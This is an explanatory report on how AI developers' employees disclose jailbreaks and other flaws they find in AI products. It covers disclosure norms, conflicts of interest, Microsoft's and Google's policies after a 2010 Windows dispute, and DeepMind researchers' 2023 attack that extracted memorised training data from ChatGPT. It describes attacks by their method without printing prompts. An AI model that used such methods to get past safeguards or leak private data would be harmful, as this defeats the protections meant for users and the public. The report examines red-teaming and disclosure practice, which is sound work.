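# How AI developers' employees disclose flaws they find in AI products

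## Why a tester's employer matters

Companies that build AI models employ many people who know how to attack them. These employees test products made by their own company, its partners and its rivals, sometimes as part of the job and sometimes in their own time. When they find a way past a product's safeguards, they must decide whom to tell, how long to wait before publishing and how much to show. Security researchers call this disclosure, and they have argued about it for decades in ordinary software. Independent researchers face the same decisions, but an employee is paid by a company that may gain or lose by the outcome. The cases run from 2010, when a Google engineer found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, to 2026, when Amazon researchers reported one in Claude Fable 5, a model from Amazon's partner Anthropic.

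Here, *developer* means the company that builds AI models or products and employs the tester, and *vendor* means the company whose product has the flaw. Sometimes they are the same company.

### Jailbreaks and software bugs

Developers train their models to refuse requests they consider dangerous. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one or a few requests, while a *universal jailbreak* works for a wide range of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of a text from ChatGPT's early days that got it to answer questions on almost any forbidden subject.

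A software bug usually sits in one company's code, but jailbreaks work through ordinary language and so apply across many different systems, as *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) points out. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". When the MLCommons team ran already known jailbreaks against eight openly downloadable models, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, though three of the eight gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The safety non-profit FAR.AI found a similar spread when it put four leading developers' models through identical tests. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two of them held up and the other two each broke for under $300. A tester who gets past one model therefore has good reason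 to suspect that others are vulnerable, but can't assume that they are.

Fixing a jailbreak is also less clear-cut than fixing a software bug. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible", and adds in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. CNAS explains that a model learns from examples where to draw the line between answering and refusing, and no set of examples puts that line in exactly the right place. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. However, FAR.AI writes that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that already has a defence. A vendor can therefore often block a particular jailbreak while remaining vulnerable to others. This makes disclosure harder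 to time, because flaws are usually published after they are fixed, and it is less clear when a jailbreak has been fixed than when a software bug has.

Jailbreaks also differ from software bugs in how a finder proves them. To show that a bug is real, a finder typically supplies a short program that triggers it. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in its own and other firms' software, says such a program almost never works as an attack without substantial further effort. A jailbreak, by contrast, may work as soon as someone pastes it in. The evidence that it works is *example output*, text or images from the attacked model, which may be the material the safeguards exist to withhold. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes one such case. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the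 AI safety training programme MATS, reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's company xAI. The model had given guidance on a chemical weapon, and Barton-Cooper redacted that evidence before sending it.

### Publish, coordinate or keep quiet

Someone who finds a flaw has roughly three options. One is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The flaw is under *embargo* while it is kept private so that the vendor can fix it. An older name for this approach is responsible disclosure. Microsoft dropped that name in 2010 because the word "responsible" provoked emotional reactions, a manager there told Dark Reading (*Microsoft Updates Vulnerability Disclosure Policies*). The main argument for coordination is that publishing a flaw helps attackers exploit it. Microsoft (2011) said it fundamentally believed that the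 probability of exploitation "rises significantly" once details are public.

*Full disclosure* means publishing all the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. Its supporters, Dark Reading reported, say that vendors patch faster when they cannot ignore a report, and that attackers may already know of the flaw. Project Zero's history gives some support to the claim about speed. Google's researchers practised coordinated disclosure for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came. The team now gives vendors 90 days and then publishes regardless. By July 2025 it had handled 2,131 flaws under a deadline and had published 95 of them without a patch. These figures show that vendors can meet a deadline. They are weaker evidence that the deadline made vendors work faster, though Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven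 years.

It is doubtful how much of this applies to jailbreaks. Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that each is typically only one part of an attack, and that an attacker able to build the other parts could manage without the published flaw. But a jailbreak prompt can be a complete attack by itself. Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, want far more openness than vendors now allow, but even they think it is unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the vendor has patched it.

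The remaining option is to say nothing, which people do more often than they defend. When Microsoft published its disclosure policy, a blogger guessed in Errata Security's *Microsoft's "Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure"* (2011) that the company had until then ignored most of the flaws its staff noticed in other firms' products, because proving that a crash is exploitable takes a lot of work. The reasoning behind the guess is sound, since staying silent avoids the effort of reporting. In a personal post, *Answering the question*, a Microsoft employee came closer to justifying silence, arguing that flaws found in-house generally stay unpublished, so attackers cannot build on them and nobody needs to rush to patch them.

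The reasoning fails if someone else finds the same flaw, and Project Zero says it has growing evidence that attackers do. Some testers also stay quiet because they fear being sued or banned. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that companies' usage policies forbid jailbreaking even for research, and calls for a *safe harbour*, a vendor's promise not to sue or ban people who test its product in good faith. Testers can also publish without telling the vendor. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withheld the successful prompts, and published the results without notifying the companies, because it considered the weaknesses to be of a kind already widely known.

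### What an employer can bias

A *conflict of interest* is a stake, such as pay, shares or loyalty, that could bias what a tester looks for, reports or withholds. Medicine has measured this effect the longest. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, cites an analysis of 132 drug studies in which those whose lead investigators had financial ties to drug companies had 3.57 times the odds of a positive result. This is a correlation, and companies may simply back the more promising drugs. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) argues that research on language technology is also susceptible because, like medicine, it needs resources that companies hold and its results make companies money. For jailbreak reports, the argument that conflicts of interest matter rests mostly on incentives, which differ with the tester's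 relation to the vendor.

When employees test their own employer's product, the employer largely chooses the target and designs the test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies could design evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. Reports also tend to understate how severe a flaw is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to boast of models that withstood outside attack, and that a written record of a danger might later help someone suing for negligence. An approaching launch gives everyone a reason to call a problem minor until the product is out. An employee who has lost an internal argument, however, may be tempted to exaggerate the flaw. The question of publishing the finding may never come up. Still, the employee is the person best placed to get the flaw fixed.

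Employees of a partner or investor are harder to predict. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the data company Scale AI, which evaluated models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers, creating a risk that its tests would suit them. A tester whose employer profits when the vendor does well has similar reasons to avoid looking for flaws in the vendor's product, to understate any that they find and to let an embargo run on. But a partner that sells the vendor's model to its own customers may share the blame if the model causes harm, which is a reason to report flaws early and forcefully. Some partners also sell a competing model. Readers who know that a tester works for a partner therefore know that the employer has a stake, but very little about whether that stake encourages or discourages disclosure.

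When a tester works for a rival developer, the obvious suspicion is that they are exaggerating the flaw. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported a debate over Google's role as watchdog of other companies, in which some suspected a disingenuous agenda. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) argued that Google benefits whenever it reduces confidence in a competitor's product. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a review of drug trials, cites head-to-head comparisons of these drugs in which the outcome favoured the funder's side in 9 out of 10 studies. A rival's tester might likewise target a competitor's newest model, rate the flaw as severe and publish in launch week. Jailbreaks differ from drug trials in that the employer's own model may have the same weakness. The tester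 then has an incentive to play the finding down or withhold it until that model is safe.

Bias can most affect judgments of severity, because testers and vendors have no agreed scale for it. Weeks after the Amazon report, CNAS still described the severity of that jailbreak as contested. Anthropic has since published a draft scale, drawn up with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The companies drafting it are also vendors whose models it will grade. The scale compares what a jailbreak gives an attacker with a baseline of what existing tools already provide. In its worked examples, a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw is serious if no other tool can find the flaw, but scores zero once every scanner can. Two honest testers with different employers could pick different baselines.

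### Declaring an interest and removing it

Declaring an interest tells readers about it, but removing it requires arranging the work so that the interest cannot influence the result. Readers can easily mistake a declaration for a solution, and experience in medicine is discouraging. Lexchin describes advisers who exaggerate after declaring a tie, to make up for the discount they expect from the audience, and others who feel that declaring it has earned them some licence. Declarations are also unreliable. Of 270 American doctors who wrote clinical guidelines published in 2020, 37.4% declared no conflict although records showed payments from industry. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* argues that a declaration reveals possible bias but gives no guidance on resolving it. According to *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research*, most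 writers on non-financial interests such as loyalty consider declaration necessary but insufficient.

Papers that report flaws in AI products usually name the tester's employer, but they may omit the tester's shareholdings or the fact that the employer's own model fails the same test.

Removing a conflict of interest takes more work and is rarely complete. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* cites the information barriers that financial firms must keep between divisions with conflicting interests. Google's Project Zero has a similar barrier. Google employees outside the team typically do not see its reports before publication, except for a few engineers who work with it, and the team reports flaws in Google's products through the same procedure an outsider would use. This takes away Google's head start, but Google still pays the team.

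Employees of different developers can also disclose flaws by publishing together. Maple's co-authors include academics and staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. The group keeps its attack prompts secret but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the evidence. Authors from competing firms can catch one another's exaggerations, but they are less likely to catch a bias they share, such as a wish for the whole industry to look safe. The group also consulted industry partners before deciding what to publish. Reviewers with no stake in any of the firms would be a better check on shared bias.

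### An engineer at home

Suppose an engineer at developer A, at home one weekend and on a private computer, finds a jailbreak of developer B's model. The engineer tries it on A's model, and it works there too. This is *own-time testing*, done outside working hours and without the employer's instruction or equipment, but the salary and the loyalty do not stop on Friday. The engineer now has to decide:

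- whether to keep testing, given that B's terms may forbid it;
- whom to tell first, when telling A gives B's competitor a head start on a fix and telling B shows a rival where A is weak;
- whether A's managers get a say in what happens to a private discovery;
- what to declare, including any shares in A and the fact that A's model fails as well;
- how severe to call the jailbreak, and measured against what;
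- when to publish, if at all, and whose fix ends the embargo if one company finishes months before the other;
- how much of the prompt and of the example output to print.

No developer seems to have published a rule for staff who jailbreak a rival's model, though an internal handbook may well contain one. The nearest precedent is a Microsoft rule for ordinary software. Since November 2010, Microsoft has required all employees to report flaws they find in other companies' products to a central team, whether they found them on company time or their own (Keizer, *Microsoft kicks off third-party bug warnings with two for Chrome*). Microsoft's current page on that team still describes the same channel for engineers' finds and does not mention AI models. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in third-party software. It makes private reporting the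 default and sets no fixed date for publication, but it leaves open whether a jailbreak of a competitor's model would count as such a flaw. OpenAI also has an even more general policy protecting employees who raise concerns about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone looking for the norms has to infer them from policies like these and from what testers have done.

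## A Google engineer, a Windows flaw and the rules for own-time research, 2010

Microsoft adopted its rule on flaws that employees find in their own time five months after a public quarrel over a flaw that a Google engineer had found in his. The engineer, Tavis Ormandy, worked on keeping Google's products secure. On Saturday 5 June 2010 he privately told Microsoft about a flaw in the help system of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 that let an attacker run commands on a victim's computer. Microsoft confirmed receipt the same day. Five days later Ormandy published the flaw, with working attack code, on Full Disclosure, a public mailing list. He said he was acting for himself, but Microsoft told its customers that the report came from Google.

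### Five days in June

Attackers had targeted the same part of Windows several times before. Ormandy (2010), in *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly*, concluded that they had quite possibly studied it already, and that releasing details of the flaw quickly would make people safer. He also complained that secrecy forces researchers to work alone on problems that need several kinds of expert. He included instructions for switching off the affected feature and a temporary patch he had written, so that readers could protect themselves.

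Microsoft's *Windows Help Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) objected that Ormandy had gone public in "less than four days" and so made broad attacks more likely. Most press reports said five days. Time zones explain part of the difference, because Ormandy posted at 1:46 a.m. on 10 June in Switzerland, when it was the afternoon of 9 June at Microsoft's headquarters. Either way, Microsoft had about three working days. Jerry Bryant, a Microsoft manager quoted in TechNewsWorld's *Quick-Draw Google Guy Put XP Users at Risk, Fumes Microsoft*, said that people who find flaws give vendors 30 days on average and that even the most aggressive give at least 14.

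Ormandy denied that he had expected a fix in five days. In a tweet quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft confirms exploits targeting Ormandy zero-day*, he wrote that he had spent those days trying to get Microsoft to agree to a fix within 60 days. Cisco Talos' *Defenders of Faith*, a blog post supporting him, also says that he asked for 60 days and that the two sides argued until 9 June without agreeing. Microsoft's statement does not mention a negotiation. If Ormandy's account is right, his real objection was to waiting with no end date. Even so, he published long before the 60 days had passed, because Microsoft would not promise a fix.

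Microsoft released the fix on 13 July, 38 days after Ormandy's private report and the same date as the US government alert *Microsoft Updates for Multiple Vulnerabilities* (CISA, 2010). In June, Brad Spengler, a security researcher who defended Ormandy, had asked whether a patch that was impossible within 60 days would now suddenly appear. *Re: Hyenas of the Security Industry* ("dislosure", 2010), a reply by an anonymous critic, quotes his message. The quick fix is consistent with Spengler's view that publication forced Microsoft to hurry, but Microsoft may also have been able to meet the 60 days all along and been unwilling to commit to them.

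The two sides also disagreed about the remedies. Microsoft said that Ormandy's analysis was incomplete and that attackers could easily get around his workaround, while Ormandy said that his workaround was identical to Microsoft's. These statements could both be true, because he had offered two workarounds, switching off the feature and installing a temporary patch. *Microsoft Security Vulnerability Disclosed* (Schwartz, 2010) reports that Microsoft told customers how to switch off the feature. Microsoft separately warned them not to count on the patch. If the patch was the workaround that attackers could get around, that supports Microsoft's argument that the company that wrote the software is best placed to find the root cause.

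### The attacks that followed

When Ormandy published, Microsoft knew of no attacks using the flaw. At first it saw only researchers testing harmless versions. *Microsoft Releases Data on Windows Zero-Day Attacks* (Prince, 2010) reports, from Microsoft data, that the first real public attacks came on 15 June and that attackers had targeted more than 10,000 computers at least once by 30 June. By 12 July the count had passed 25,000 computers in over 100 countries, according to a news report reposted on Vulners. These figures count attempted attacks, not infections. By July the attackers had become careless, and about half of the operating systems they tried were not vulnerable. Attempts also rose sharply just after Microsoft announced that a fix was coming.

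The timing supports Microsoft's warning, because attacks on thousands of computers within three weeks are hard to explain without the published code. Someone may still have been using the flaw quietly before June, as Ormandy feared, and Microsoft could have missed it.

Ormandy defended the code mainly by saying that Microsoft would have ignored a report without it. That is a good reason to send working code to Microsoft, but not enough to justify publishing it. In his post he hinted at a further reason, that security professionals need working attacks to do their jobs. He could have published the warning and the workaround and withheld the code for at least a few weeks. Pender (2010), in *Attackers Exploit Windows XP Bug Exposed by Google Researcher*, thought that if nobody had paid attention to Ormandy, perhaps nobody would have been exploiting the flaw, but it was an open question whether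 Microsoft would have been fixing it.

### Whose research was it?

Ormandy ended his post by saying he did "not speak for or represent anyone but myself". A Google spokesperson told Forbes that his views on disclosure were personal and did not reflect the company's. Microsoft still blamed Google. In *Microsoft Wrongly Accusing Google*, the blogger mrb counted eight mentions of Google and none of Ormandy in two Microsoft posts. On 25 June, after Ormandy objected, Microsoft added to its statement his view that he had acted as an independent researcher. It also added its own view that nobody could separate the roles of independent researcher and employee, and that what employees do, "when related to the work they are doing at a technology company", should reflect their employer's policies.

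Google and Microsoft were bitter rivals, so each had reasons to present the matter as it did. SC Magazine's *When a zero-day is less about the bug* said Google would surely not want a Microsoft researcher to publish an attack on Gmail a few days after reporting it. Andrew Storms of the security company nCircle publicly asked whether Ormandy was deliberately worsening the companies' feud. None of the critics produced evidence that Google had directed the work.

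Blaming the employer can also discourage reports. Ray (2010), in *Re: Hyenas of the Security Industry*, concluded that a finder who tries and fails to negotiate with Microsoft may bring trouble on their employer. The alternatives Ray listed included saying nothing, selling the flaw and publishing it without warning. Ormandy took the last course in May 2013, when he posted details of another Windows flaw to the same mailing list without telling Microsoft first. SC Media's *Google engineer posts exploit for Windows kernel bug* reported that he added working attack code the following month. Microsoft knew of targeted attacks by the time it released a fix in July, according to Dark Reading's *Hackers Tap Windows Bug Revealed By Google Researcher*. Ormandy had accused Microsoft of treating researchers with "great hostility" and advised others to contact it only under a pseudonym. A pseudonym would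 keep the employer out of the dispute, but it would also hide any conflict of interest from the vendor and the public.

### What makes research personal

Ormandy's critics and defenders argued over his working hours, equipment, accounts, inside knowledge and field of work. Spengler said Ormandy had worked on his own time, and nobody showed otherwise. But hours are hard to check and mean little for someone who thinks about security all day. Ormandy readily admitted he had discussed the flaw with colleagues. In *Re: Hyenas of the Security Industry* (2010), his reply to the anonymous critic, he compared this to chatting over lunch about weekend plans.

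The critic had also found a 2008 blog post in which Ormandy described using tools he had developed at work to look for flaws in Windows software. Ormandy answered that he had used no Google tools this time, and that the earlier tool was open source, so anyone could download it. Equipment is even weaker evidence of whether a jailbreak was found on the employer's behalf, because the work may need only a home computer and an ordinary subscription. The equipment would matter if the tester used the employer's attack-generating software or computing power.

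Ormandy wrote from a personal email address. The choice of account matters more when the target is an AI model, because the tester usually has to log in to the vendor's service and accept its terms. An engineer who jailbreaks a rival's model through the employer's corporate account has involved the employer, even outside working hours.

Ormandy's claim seems weakest on inside knowledge. He thanked a fellow researcher for solving one step and wrote that without "extremely smart colleagues" he would probably have given up. But engineers still have their skills and friendships outside work, and an employer can't reasonably claim everything they do with them. Confidential information is different, though nothing suggests that Google held any about the Windows help system. An employee of an AI developer, however, may know which attacks beat the employer's own unreleased model, and trying them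 on a rival's model would take that knowledge outside the company.

Microsoft's statement of 25 June makes a person's field of work the deciding test of whether research is personal. By that test, Ormandy's research plainly was not, since he looked for security flaws for a living. Under a strict reading, the people best able to find flaws are the least free to do so privately, while an accountant at Google could have published the same discovery without involving the company. Many people fall between these two cases, such as Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who later tested an image generator in his own time.

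Whether a tester used work hours, equipment or accounts is reasonable evidence of whether the employer took part. But a tester who works privately still has a stake in the employer's success, and so should name the employer and say that the work was private. Ormandy wrote in his post that he represented nobody else, but he didn't say that he worked for Google. Readers of the list may well have known, but customers who read about the post in the news had to learn who employed him from others.

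The anonymous critic quoted Google's code of conduct, which told staff to avoid conflicts of interest. But the code was concerned with employees who might benefit themselves at the expense of Google or its users, and an employee who harmed a competitor would not obviously have broken it. The critic had a stronger argument in Google's public statement that its security team followed responsible disclosure when reporting flaws to other companies. Ormandy had not followed it, at least as Microsoft understood the term, so either he was acting privately or he had ignored his team's stated procedure.

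### What California law settles

California has a legal test for own-time work, but it governs who owns inventions. Many employment contracts require staff to sign their inventions over to the employer. Under Section 2870 of the California Labor Code, such a contract cannot cover an invention that an employee developed entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secrets. The employer can still claim the invention if it relates to the employer's business or to its current or demonstrably planned research, or if it results from work the employee did for the employer.

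An engineer at an AI developer who builds an automatic jailbreaking tool at home might therefore have to hand it over to the employer, because testing models is part of the employer's business. In law, the engineer's field of work can matter more than the use of free time and a private computer, much as it did to Microsoft in 2010.

A single jailbreak prompt, or the mere knowledge that another company's product has a flaw, is probably not an invention. Even if the employer owned the tool, section 2870 would not determine whether the engineer could tell the vendor or the public about the flaw, though a confidentiality clause in the contract might. Section 2871 allows contracts that require employees to report their inventions to the employer in confidence. An employer that stretched this to cover flaws could learn of a weakness in a rival's product before the rival did. Neither section covers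 when to publish or how to protect the public. California law would probably not have governed Ormandy's case, because he worked in Switzerland.

### Microsoft puts the employer in charge

If an employer has to answer for what its staff find at home, it will want to control how they disclose it. Microsoft's rule of November 2010 gave it that control. The rule required staff to report flaws in other companies' products to Microsoft and to follow coordinated disclosure, even for flaws they found in their own time. Before then, according to Dark Reading, Microsoft had only encouraged staff to report such flaws to it. Microsoft did not mention Ormandy when it announced the rule in April 2011. Keizer asked whether Microsoft expected others to follow, and mentioned Google's engineers. Mike Reavey, who directed Microsoft's security response, said he would like the industry to move in that direction.

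Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Reloaded* (2011) says the central team is there to help employees, because reporting a flaw to another company can be complicated. Under the procedure in Microsoft's disclosure document of the same year, the team writes a report for the vendor and rates the flaw on the scale Microsoft uses for its own products. If the vendor needs attack code to investigate, the team shares it privately. The team asks for regular progress updates and publishes an advisory without technical details, either when the vendor publishes its own or later. It may warn the public earlier if the details are already public, if attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor has not responded after many attempts to reach it.

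Under this rule, Ormandy would have handed his finding to a company team and waited. He could not have published the code, and he could not have set a deadline, because the rule contains none. Security experts criticised that omission at the time. A vendor that keeps responding can postpone publication until attackers find the flaw. When a flaw affects several vendors, the team normally waits until all the known ones have released a fix. For a jailbreak that works on many models, the embargo would last until the slowest developer released a fix.

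Under the rule, Microsoft also learns of a flaw in a rival's product before the rival does. Microsoft's document describes no barrier between the central team and the groups that build Microsoft's products, such as the one Google later put around Project Zero. It also does not specify whether employees who find a flaw in their own time may claim public credit or a reward from the vendor. The document describes the team's task as handling flaws that could affect the security of Microsoft's own platform, while the announcement refers to any third-party product or service. It is therefore unclear whether the 2011 rule would apply today if a Microsoft engineer jailbroke a rival's chatbot that has no connection to Windows.

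### Google sets deadlines

On 20 July 2010, six weeks after Ormandy's post, he and six other members of Google's security team published *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse et al., 2010). They argued that vendors were using the word "responsible" to put off fixes, sometimes for years, while attackers rediscovered the same flaws. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing a critical flaw in widely used software, the same period Ormandy said he had asked Microsoft for. Google had said in June that his views on disclosure were not the company's, but by late July it had adopted at least some of them.

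The new policy would not clearly have covered what Ormandy did in June. Google said it would support researchers who published after a vendor missed a deadline or refused to address the problem, and researchers who set a shorter deadline when there was evidence that attackers already knew of the flaw. Ormandy suspected that they knew but had no evidence, and Microsoft had declined to promise a date for a fix, which is not quite the same as refusing to fix the flaw. The policy promised support for staff who set deadlines but did not require anyone to set one, and it did not mention work done in employees' own time.

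Microsoft thought 60 days unrealistic. Reavey said some fixes could take a year or more because the company had to make sure they did not cause worse problems, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft Revises Policy on Reporting Security Flaws* (2010). In 2013 Google cut the period to seven days for flaws attackers were already using, according to Dark Reading's *Google Sets New 'Aggressive' 7-Day Deadline For Vendors To Reveal Or Fix*. Project Zero, which Google set up in 2014, gave vendors 90 days for other flaws.

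The 90-day limit led to another dispute in January, when Microsoft (2015) complained that Google had published a Windows flaw two days before a planned fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. The next month Project Zero added a grace period. According to MacRumors, the team now waits for a patch if the vendor says before the deadline that it will arrive within the following 14 days. That rule would have avoided the dispute with Microsoft. Project Zero has since added up to 30 days for users to install a fix, and since July 2025 it has named the vendor and the product within a week of reporting a flaw, according to a post on RedGem.

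Fixed deadlines are especially useful when the finder works for a competitor. If every vendor gets 90 days, a Google employee cannot pick the week that would hurt Microsoft most, or quietly give a partner longer. Microsoft's rule also avoids suspicion of bias, by leaving the date mostly to the vendor, but the vendor can then delay disclosure for its own convenience. Under Google's approach, Google still chooses the length of the deadline and which products to examine.

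### Does OpenAI's policy cover a rival's model?

OpenAI's outbound disclosure policy of September 2025 resembles Microsoft's rule more than Google's because it sets no fixed date for publication. A security engineer must review every report before it leaves the company, and if an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report. A programme manager handles contact with the vendor. Publication usually needs the vendor's consent.

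OpenAI's exceptions, however, are much broader than Microsoft's. OpenAI may publish if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor is unresponsive or has not acted diligently, if it and the vendor differ materially about how severe the flaw is, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public interest. These exceptions give OpenAI a lot of discretion when the vendor is a competitor. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy altogether, so a vendor cannot rely on it.

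Unlike Microsoft's 2011 document, OpenAI's allows it to share a finding with government bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, without the vendor's consent and even instead of telling the vendor. How useful this is depends heavily on what officials do with the information, as became clear in 2026 when a report by Amazon researchers on Claude Fable 5 reached the government.

The policy covers flaws that OpenAI's staff notice while using other companies' software. A jailbreak of a rival's chatbot could fit, because the chatbot is commercial software and the list of detection methods ends with a catch-all. But reports typically list the affected versions and an impact such as memory corruption. Those details don't suit a jailbreak well, which suggests that the drafters had ordinary bugs in mind. The policy would easily cover a flaw that let one user of the chatbot read another's conversations,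 but it probably covers a prompt that gets the model to answer a forbidden question only if OpenAI chooses to treat that as a vulnerability.

The policy is also about what OpenAI discovers as a company. Unlike Microsoft's rule, it does not mention employees' own time. An OpenAI engineer who jailbreaks a competitor's model at home cannot tell from the policy whether the finding must go through internal review or whether they may report it directly to the competitor.

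## Google DeepMind researchers and OpenAI's ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, attacked OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of their jobs and named their employer on the first page of their paper. Tavis Ormandy, by contrast, had insisted that his attack on Windows had nothing to do with his job at Google. The DeepMind researchers told OpenAI privately what they had found, waited 90 days, and then published with Google's permission. By the spring of 2025, current and former staff were complaining that the laboratory had begun to block papers of this kind. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped lead the ChatGPT study, had by then left for a competitor.

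### What the researchers got out of ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. A chatbot that recites this text can reveal personal details or copyrighted work, so developers try to train it not to. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to recite a great deal of its training data despite this training. This was a narrow jailbreak by the definition used here, since it released memorised text but did not make the model answer forbidden questions.

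The team recovered more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data for about $200 in fees, and estimated that someone with more money could extract about a gigabyte. It counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row exactly matched a nine-terabyte collection of public web text. This method gave a conservative count. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150, about twice as many as the automatic check had found.

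The researchers also checked 15,000 outputs for personal data and found some in 16.9% of them. That share is a poor guide to how many people the leak exposed, because the category included fax numbers, web addresses and social media handles as well as street addresses and birthdays, and the researchers put the number of individuals in the dozens. They confirmed the data by finding it on the public web, so everything they confirmed was already public. The leak may well have hurt OpenAI's reputation more than it hurt the people whose details came out, which matters because most of the researchers worked for OpenAI's rival, Google DeepMind.

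### Ninety days

The team gave a timeline in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, who was working on an unrelated paper, noticed ChatGPT behaving oddly. On 31 July the team realised that the odd output was training data. It sent OpenAI a draft of its paper on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November.

Nasr and colleagues called 90 days a standard period and cited the policy of Google's Project Zero. The fixed deadline made it hard to accuse them of picking the date to hurt OpenAI. But the 90 days began only when the team told OpenAI, a month after realising what it had found. The team apparently wrote the paper first, as academics naturally do, although OpenAI needed only a short report to start work.

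The trick was also public for most of the autumn, despite the embargo. In early August several other people independently discovered it, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. Like Nasr's team at first, they did not realise that the text it produced was training data. An attacker who did realise this could have used the trick at any time, which is a fair argument against waiting longer than 90 days.

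The researchers believed that OpenAI's countermeasures had made it safe to publish, and they wanted to warn companies not to use language models for privacy-sensitive work "without extreme safeguards". The countermeasures turned out to be patchy. When a 404 Media reporter tried the attack, ChatGPT refused (*Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*). But the attack apparently still worked for a reporter at The Decoder through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sold access to OpenAI's models (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*). Writers for Mondaq reproduced the result in some cases that December (*ChatGPT leaking data*).

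The researchers had warned the makers of every model they studied, but their disclosure statement does not mention Microsoft or any other company that resold one of the models. Unless a vendor passes the warning on to partners that sell its model, some customers will still be exposed when the embargo ends.

The warning to companies applied with or without the patch. The researchers explained in their blog post that blocking one prompt leaves the memorised data in the model. OpenAI could hardly have removed that data in 90 days, so the team might never have published if it had waited for a real fix.

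ChatGPT later began to flag the prompts as a violation of its terms of service, 404 Media reported. There is no sign that OpenAI acted against the researchers, who thanked the company in their paper for helping to mitigate the flaw. People had done useful work by testing the fix after publication and finding holes in it, but anyone who repeated their test now risked breaking the rules.

### Real people in the examples

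The team had to print some of the memorised text to prove memorisation. In one appendix they reproduced the 100 longest passages, including a financial firm's legal notice and a website's terms of service, and redacted sensitive details such as phone numbers and email addresses. In another they printed a complete, unedited transcript several pages long, in which the model mostly outputs book reviews and publicity for novelists. This example was a sensible choice because it shows the leak at full length and mostly involves people who were seeking publicity.

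Redacting personal details from text that came from the web spares people some publicity but doesn't hide the details from a determined reader. 404 Media's reporter traced some of the printed passages to particular websites. A reader could do the same with a passage from which the researchers had removed a phone number, and might find the number on the original page. Researchers who redact dangerous instructions face a different problem, because the text itself can do the harm.

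The disclosure statement also covers only the companies. OpenAI got 90 days' notice, but the researchers describe no attempt to contact the people whose details ChatGPT had given out. There were only dozens of them, so contacting them might have been possible. But doing so would have spread knowledge of the flaw during the embargo, and a stranger's message about ChatGPT and their phone number would have alarmed some of them for little benefit, because they could not make OpenAI remove the data any faster.

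### The missing Google models

Seven of the ten authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and three of those seven also listed a university. The other three came from Cornell, the University of California, Berkeley and ETH Zurich. The paper also lists what each author did, including that Google DeepMind staff ran the queries to ChatGPT. The authors disclosed their employers clearly but did not discuss how Google might benefit from bad news about ChatGPT, though most readers could infer this.

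The team published results for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and several others, but none for Google's, so it is harder to tell how Google's models would have done. The team called ChatGPT "the least private model we have studied". Readers could take this to mean that ChatGPT was less private than all its competitors, including Google's models, but the results do not support that conclusion.

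Nasr and colleagues also wrote that, as far as they knew, the attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other production model "that we have tested". They did not name the other models, so readers cannot tell whether the claim covers Google's chatbot. If it does, the researchers passed up a chance to report a good result for their employer. Google had published some information about memorisation, however. The paper cited the technical report on Google's PaLM 2 model among its sources for an estimate, based on a less aggressive test, that many models memorise roughly 1% of their training data.

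The explanation may be innocent, because employees usually need permission to attack their employer's products and publish what they find. A second study suggests that this permission was not easy to get.

### The 2024 study and OpenAI's permission

An overlapping team soon found a flaw that Google and OpenAI shared. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could recover a small part of the internal workings of some commercial models, including a measurement that gives a clue to a model's total size. This cost under $20 for two of OpenAI's older models. Unlike a jailbreak, the attack took information about the model instead of making it misbehave, but the researchers faced the same decisions about disclosure.

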